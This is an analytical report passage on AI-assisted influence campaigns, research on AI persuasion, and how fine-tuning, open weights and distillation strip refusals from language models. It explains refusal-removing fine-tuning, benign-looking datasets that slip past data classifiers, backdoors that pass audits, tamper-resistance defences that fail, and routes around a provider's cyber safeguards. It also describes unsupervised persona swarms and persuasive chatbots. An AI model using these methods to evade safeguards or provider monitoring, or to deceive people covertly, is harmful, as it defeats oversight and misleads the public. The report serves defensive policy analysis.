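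Models have improved greatly since 2023, so *u* is probably close to 1 for short posts, and most of the remaining cost is the reviewer. Some operators don't use a reviewer. The producer of fake news in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second program could queue the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 300 false stories.

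### The rest of the budget

Musser's figures cover only the cost of writing posts, and Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more. If writing takes up 20% of a campaign's budget, cutting that expense by 80% makes the whole campaign only 16% cheaper.

That figure is too low if AI also reduces the other costs, and there is some evidence that it does. The operators of the Malaysian election platform used Claude Code to build the dashboards that controlled their fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese network whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social media sites. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-run radio operation used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score the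 staff's articles, and to recommend whom to fire.

The table below continues the invented example with a budget of $100,000.

| | No AI | AI drafts the posts | AI also halves the account work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $20,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Running accounts | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Reaching an audience | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $84,000 | $64,000 |

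Reaching an audience means paying for things like advertising, airtime, influencers and accounts that already have followers, and a language model can't make any of these much cheaper. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who worked on proposals for Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, to run covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. At Musser's $0.44 a post, that would buy nearly 1.4 million posts written by people, so the text can hardly have been the main expense. One of the proposals, for what looked like an election interference team, included recruiting local agents and organising large events. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

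### What the campaigns reached

Anthropic traced one influence operation, GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. At an hour per article, one person working full-time would have needed more than four years to write them. Many were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, sometimes with opposite slants for different audiences. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles, but hardly anyone else did. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

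GTG-84005, the Malaysian platform, also stayed in Category Two, although its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account. Those figures are weak evidence of a real audience, because the platform could generate views itself, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. The Istanbul company behind the platform sold access to clients, and LKM Company seems to have worked for paying customers too. A client who judges a campaign by the number of articles or views may be satisfied with one that nobody reads, which would help explain why people keep paying for such campaigns.

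Government employees may have similar incentives. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". By the user's account, these involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. One report claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments.

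The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign seems to have gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's memes on several sites, but none of its YouTube videos had more than four views when they looked.

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more networks that probably originated in China. One blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest. OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if their critics look like foreign agents, but it reported that the operators were exploiting concerns the public already had, and it found no evidence that they changed anyone's opinion.

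A Russian campaign put much more effort into looking respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They did not use ChatGPT for the institute's articles. Of the 36 that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Copying was already easy without AI, and it gave the site genuine scholarship to display. The campaign's posts had few views, but its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

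Two other campaigns placed articles in real news outlets. One, which OpenAI calls "No Bell", probably originated in Russia. Its operator used ChatGPT to write commentary praising Russia. African news sites published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not appear to exist, and OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline. The other, "Trolling Stone", defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The people involved worked from several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia. Their Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentine news sites carried some of their articles.

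| Operation | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and tariffs (China) | Fake accounts on X | One |
| GTG-54002 | Its own fake news sites and X accounts | Two |
| GTG-84005 (Malaysia) | Its own fake X accounts and news site | Two |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Its own website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Three, lower end |
| Rybar's content farm (Russia) | X and Telegram accounts, many with large followings | Three, top end |
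| "Trolling Stone" | Argentine news sites | Four, lower end |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | African news sites | Four, lower end |
| GTG-04001 (Central African Republic) | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |

### Why established outlets reached further

The operations at the bottom of the table all used outlets that already had an audience. GTG-04001 is the clearest case. Its operator, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on 98.9 FM. According to an All Eyes on Wagner investigation, the Russian mercenary Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, years before language models could write a usable script. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training course for journalists in exchange for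 airtime. Listeners heard Russian talking points in what sounded like ordinary local programmes.

A radio station like this gives an influence operation regular listeners who have some reason to trust it, and other outlets may repeat what it broadcasts. Social media companies can't take it off the air, though they can quickly delete a thousand fake accounts.

Russian state media also benefit from AI. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for outlets including Sputnik and RT, and at least one of them wrote copy that went on air. They used Claude to translate, shorten and reframe stories, so that one employee could produce much more. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output came from Claude. AI should not be credited with the outlets' whole audience, since they would have broadcast something without it.

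The Rybar case happened to provide a nearly controlled test of how much a tweet's reach depends on the account that posts it. A user generated seven tweets with one ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical and some of the views may have been artificial, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1.

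A weakness of the Breakout Scale is that its upper categories depend on the kind of outlet that carries the material, not on how many people see it. "Trolling Stone" reached Category Four through regional news sites. Rybar stayed in Category Three because OpenAI did not see mainstream outlets repeating its content, even though its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers and its material may well have reached more people than "Trolling Stone" did.

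### How far a conversation changes opinions

Propaganda that reaches people is of little use if it doesn't persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

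The most persuasive standard model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. Conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message by the same model, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change.

The most worrying result for covert campaigns is that a small model can be made at least as persuasive as a far larger one. Hackenburg and colleagues first fine-tuned open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which made no significant difference. They had more success with a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's views. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight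 model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems that bypass developers' safeguards. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and it depended on tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion. A covert operator would also need an open-weight replacement for the reward model and a way to collect or obtain similar data.

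Making the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by another 2.2 percentage points.

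The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs short of true ones.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. This is a reason to doubt the value of the Malaysian platform's constituency-by-constituency targeting, although British policy questions may be a poor guide to messages about race and religion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring in two American studies. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, it did not find conversation clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

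*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) studies elections. Short chats with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to stay truthful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken expert human persuaders in written conversation.

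### From a willing participant to a covert campaign

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and Nature Asia notes that those in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. The results are good evidence that an AI's arguments can persuade people who read them, but little evidence of how many people would read those arguments outside an experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside a survey. Their participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes, which suggests genuine interest. However, they had signed up to answer questions for money, while someone scrolling through a feed has plenty of other things to look at.

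If a network of fake accounts replies to 100,000 people, 1% of them get into a proper conversation, and each of those 1,000 people moves by 10 points, the average change across everyone contacted is 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, the average is 0.04 points. The 1% is an invented figure, and a campaign that picked its targets well might do better. Even a small average change could matter in a very close election.

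It is harder to guess how deception would change the effect. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may be on guard, in which case a chatbot posing as a neighbour or colleague would be more persuasive than the experiments suggest. But people may trust a chatbot in a university study more than a stranger who starts talking to them about politics.

At least one covert operation, GTG-84006, has used AI to converse with its targets. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This helped the operation get attention, because people answer messages from someone they know, but it also limited its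 reach to that one man's contacts. Anthropic did not measure whether any of them changed their minds.

### Whether more supply means more influence

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown. The internet already holds far more false material than anyone could read, and most people see very little of it. People who consume a lot of it tend to seek it out because it fits what they already believe. On this view, demand and distribution limit how much misinformation people consume, so making it easier to produce changes little.

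The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign fits this argument. The agency employed people to write its posts, yet 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Most of the 2026 cases fit it too. LKM Company had thousands of articles but no readers, and the International Burke Institute copied most of its articles.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite the same Twitter study but attribute the agency's weak results partly to the limits of human staff, who could not test thousands of messages or adapt to every reply. They warn of swarms of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal across platforms, vary what they write and respond to events with little human supervision. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in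 *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, discuss the risks for Africa, where several of the campaigns above targeted audiences.

The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so hundreds of apparently independent voices could influence someone whom no single argument would persuade. The persuasion experiments did not test this, because each participant talked to one chatbot. A swarm could also join small communities and stay for months, building its own audience instead of buying one. If that worked, distribution would become cheaper too, and the argument from demand and distribution would be much weaker.

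So far this is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Some of the 2026 operations had some features of a swarm. For example, the Iranian opposition group's agents shared long-term memory files, but a human committee still approved their output. None of the cases in the table involved thousands of personas adapting on their own and winning over a real community.

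The companies' cases can't settle the dispute. In several, Anthropic closed the accounts before the campaign could attract an audience, and some of those campaigns might have grown. A swarm that passed for a genuine community would also be the hardest to discover, and one running on an open-weight model would not appear in a provider's records.

Some operations don't need a large audience. The Chinese user whom OpenAI banned described posting a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. The user also described provoking another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm the cause. Harassment succeeds if it wears down one person, so text that is easy to produce helps even if nobody else reads it. Schroeder and colleagues also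 describe operations that target the web crawlers collecting training data for language models. They think that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which repeats the same articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, exists mainly to supply these crawlers with text.

Evidence from elections is limited. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova using Claude to amplify false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The Kenyan operator was already attacking opposition politicians who may stand in 2027. GTG-54002 targeted the United States and Brazil, which both held elections in 2026, but Anthropic found no sign that its articles had reached many people in either country. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimated how any of these operations affected votes. To do that, researchers would need to know who saw the material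 and how those people would have voted otherwise, and model providers have neither kind of data.

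## Fine-tuning, open weights and distillation

Anyone who can train a model further can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A new model distilled from it may never learn to refuse them.

### Why further training removes refusals

In fine-tuning, the user supplies example requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. The training process then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use the standard form:

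loss = −Σ log *p*(*a* | *x*)

where *x* is a request, *a* is the answer the user wants, *p*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and Σ adds up the results for all the examples. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and an answer with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1.

A model that has learned to refuse gives harmful answers a very low probability, so a fine-tuning example containing one produces a large loss. Training reduces the loss by making that answer more likely, which makes a refusal less likely because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. The loss does not measure whether the model still refuses other requests. A careful developer can add examples of refusals to the training set, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

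This works quickly because the model already has the abilities that its refusals hide. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. An attacker who removes the wrapper doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

In an early demonstration, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They tested it on 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 lost its refusals in the same way. Fine-tuning on at most 100 examples largely undid safety training that had used thousands or millions of examples.

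Another set of ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful, yet after fine-tuning on it, both models complied with almost any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets also weakened refusals, though less severely. A company that fine-tunes a model to improve its customer service could therefore make the model less safe without intending to or noticing.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks. They tried many settings for each attack and kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

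The limit on lost knowledge matters because a damaged model may agree to every request but be unable to help. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, which suggests that size alone does not protect a model.

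### Checks on fine-tuning services

A provider that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, test the resulting model and monitor what the customer does with it. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that people could still remove a model's refusals through fine-tuning services that moderate training data.

Providers first screen the fine-tuning data. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), they rely mainly on classifiers that look for harmful content in the examples, and they reject a dataset if the classifiers flag too much of it. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which OpenAI rejects the whole job if its filters flag a single example.

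Such a rule blocks crude attacks like the first one by Qi and colleagues, but it can also reject honest customers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand. A customer with 100 examples then has about a 10% chance of rejection, and a customer with 1,000 has a 63% chance. The provider can make the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful examples.

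A classifier that checks each training item separately also cannot detect the items' combined effect on the model. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) studies datasets that have harmless content and resemble an ordinary customer's request, but are meant to weaken the model's refusals. No single item in such a dataset should be flagged, so a more accurate per-item classifier would not solve the problem.

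The provider can instead test the model after training to see what effect the data had. OpenAI does this too. A model that has stopped refusing altogether should be easy to catch, however innocent its training data looked. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular signal, is harder to find because the model passes any test that lacks the signal. Qi and colleagues expected backdoors to be a practical problem for such audits. The provider also has to decide how much weakening of the model's safeguards to accept, since ordinary data causes some, and a security firm may have good reasons to want a model that refuses less.

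The provider monitors a fine-tuned model for as long as the customer uses it. The classifiers that check requests and answers are separate programs, so fine-tuning does not affect them. If the provider finds misuse, it can withdraw the model. Monitoring can still miss harmful requests that look like routine work, and it may detect others only after the model has answered.

Because providers run the training themselves, they can also mix their own examples of refusals into the customer's data, so that the training loss rises if the model stops refusing. Hossain and colleagues point out that this kind of defence requires control over the fine-tuning, which developers of open-weight models give up when they release the weights.

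### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers have to build any tamper resistance into an open-weight model before they release it. One approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so that removing its refusals does not expose any.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every such document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they ran some of these documents through a classifier and kept the ones it rated harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

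The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for 10,000 training steps. Other researchers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps, and often far fewer.

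Training for 10,000 steps takes little computing. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining the training text would be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The dataset they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

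Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given the relevant passage. Circuit breaking, a second technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can already find the passage may gain little from asking a model about it.

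OpenAI tried a milder approach, with less encouraging results. Before training gpt-oss, its open-weight model, the company filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The remaining data may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from.

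Even strict filtering of training data suits biology much better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in few documents. Facts about an unusual virus may fit that description, but most of the knowledge needed for a cyberattack doesn't. Attacking software takes much the same programming skills as repairing it, and removing everything that teaches those skills would ruin the model for ordinary customers.

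Another difficulty is that a filter on the original training data can come too early to prevent hacking skills that emerge in later training. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), is an example. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted by SemiAnalysis, it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company said the model's hacking skills emerged at that stage.

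Filtering also does little against influence operations, because they depend on fluent writing, which a developer cannot remove from a language model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly against general tendencies too, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply, because these don't depend on rare facts. In earlier experiments by other researchers, removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust.

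### Training models to resist tampering

A second approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals hard to remove. In some versions, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails.

Developers of these methods have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. However, a review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. One likely reason is that developers test against the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders can try others. The figure of 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* may also be too high, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models.

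Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against weak attacks. In one test, where the attack had at most 64 steps and only 2% of its training data was harmful, a defence called Booster with carefully chosen settings cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher for every defence they retested in this way.

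Some defences also made the model perform worse. A published version of Llama 3 with a defence called TAR scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Few people would choose it when the undefended version is also free to download.

These defences could still stop a casual user or prevent a business from weakening its model by accident. They offer much less protection against a criminal group or a state, since anyone who can run 64 steps of training can probably run 1,000.

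### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

A developer that expects attackers to alter its model can try the alterations first and see how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company played the role of an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods.

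Wallace and colleagues easily removed the model's refusals by training it further with rewards for compliance. Its refusal rate for unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It generally did slightly better than other open-weight models, but it was still worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on most of the company's own tests.

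The fine-tuned model barely improved at hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security puzzles, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where it had to link several steps of an attack, it never succeeded without hints. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time, misusing tools and abandoning promising ideas. The original model had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference.

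OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. The researchers used fairly simple scaffolds, and their training puzzles included no real undiscovered flaws. They also did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

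Wallace and colleagues also warn that small gains can accumulate over a series of releases. If every new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the last, no single release looks alarming, but ten of them compound to a 63% increase. They recommend judging a model by its absolute danger as well as by how much it adds. By mid-2026, open-weight models had become much better at the long tasks that gpt-oss failed.

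### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation trains a student model on a stronger model's answers. The student does not learn to refuse unless those answers include refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers can leave them out. The provider's classifiers and account monitoring are not part of the answers, so the student cannot acquire them.

Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission in 2026. It attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. Anthropic said the campaign used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's step-by-step reasoning, mainly on programming and other long tasks, and that Alibaba's Qwen models were trained on it.

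Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over two weeks in July. It said both companies secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. The other accused companies were Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

Zhipu's campaign was smaller, at 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days, but it is more relevant to cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public data about software flaws into hacking puzzles and looked for a strong American model to solve them. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, which it used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic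 said Zhipu's employees chose these two models because they judged the safeguards weaker.

If this account is right, Fable's safeguards protected it, but Zhipu could still get what it wanted elsewhere. Any capable model with weak safeguards can serve as a teacher, including an older one from the same provider. The account also makes it less likely that GLM-5.3's hacking skills simply emerged from practice at ordinary programming.

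These are allegations by a competitor, based on records that outsiders cannot inspect. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* repeats several of them without including replies from the companies, but it does report that a US intelligence advisory named six Chinese firms and that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the companies gained. Some of the traffic was for grading answers or cleaning data, and Anthropic did not show how much worse the resulting models would have been without Claude.

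Providers can make copying their models less rewarding. Anthropic now shows Claude's users a summary of the model's reasoning, which is less useful for training a student model than the full text. It has also built classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and it can require users with suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

There is independent evidence that some Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards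 on.

### How far open-weight models lag

A provider that restricts a powerful closed model gains time until an open-weight model matches it. Researchers estimate this time by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with that of the closed model it matches. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Epoch AI have both published estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
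|---|---|---|
| AISI, for January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The general figure is Epoch AI's average for the period since January 2026. The two groups behind the July and October estimates use different tests, so the difference between the estimates does not show that the gap grew.

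The lag also depends on the task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tests of individual skills. It was nearly 7 months behind on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, reported by eWeek, show a similar pattern. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test that involves finding known flaws, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%. On a test of building working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

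In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro publicly in November. Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest network.

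The difference in ability between closed and open-weight models can grow even if the lag between them stays constant. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of six and a half months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open-weight models can. The open-weight models available to attackers also keep improving, even if they never catch up.

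By restricting access to Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a lead of roughly four to seven months. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. They count GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, as the first such model. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026. But by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a model newer than Mythos Preview.

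Whether a head start gives defenders enough time depends on how fast people repair their systems. Suppose defenders have a six-month head start, find a flaw in the first month and issue a fix two months later. An organisation that installs the fix within three months is protected just in time, but one that takes a year is exposed for nine months after the head start ends. Many hospitals, factories and small firms update slowly.

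Security fixes can also help attackers, because they reveal where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the GLM-5.3 model fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws first helps defenders less if attackers can use the fix before users receive it.

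Developers can also temporarily restrict access to open-weight models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments. By late October, Ament and colleagues described the model as widely available.

### The dispute over open release

Restricting closed models is still valuable if it delays attackers by several months and defenders use that time. Some commentators think such restrictions have become pointless. Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter on the Lawfare website that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. He wrote this in the week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted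 attacks. Uren is right that restrictions cannot keep an ability from attackers for long.

Releasing weights can be justified even if the restrictions work, because independent researchers need the weights for many kinds of safety research. Hossain and colleagues could not have run most of their attacks on a closed model, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how filtering works. Outsiders who rely on a provider's service can test only what the provider allows, and the provider may change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

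Open-weight models help defenders too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records or details of its security weaknesses to another company. A security tester can use one without the risk that a classifier will block legitimate work. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 helped identify 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

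Open release also limits the power of a few companies. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, withdraw it or decide which organisations may use its strongest abilities. A user who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does later. This matters especially to researchers and governments outside the countries where the leading companies are based.

Attackers who use open-weight models get the same privacy, low prices and freedom from interference as legitimate users. AISI acknowledges the benefits of open release but describes the risk from highly capable hacking models as persistent and irreversible.

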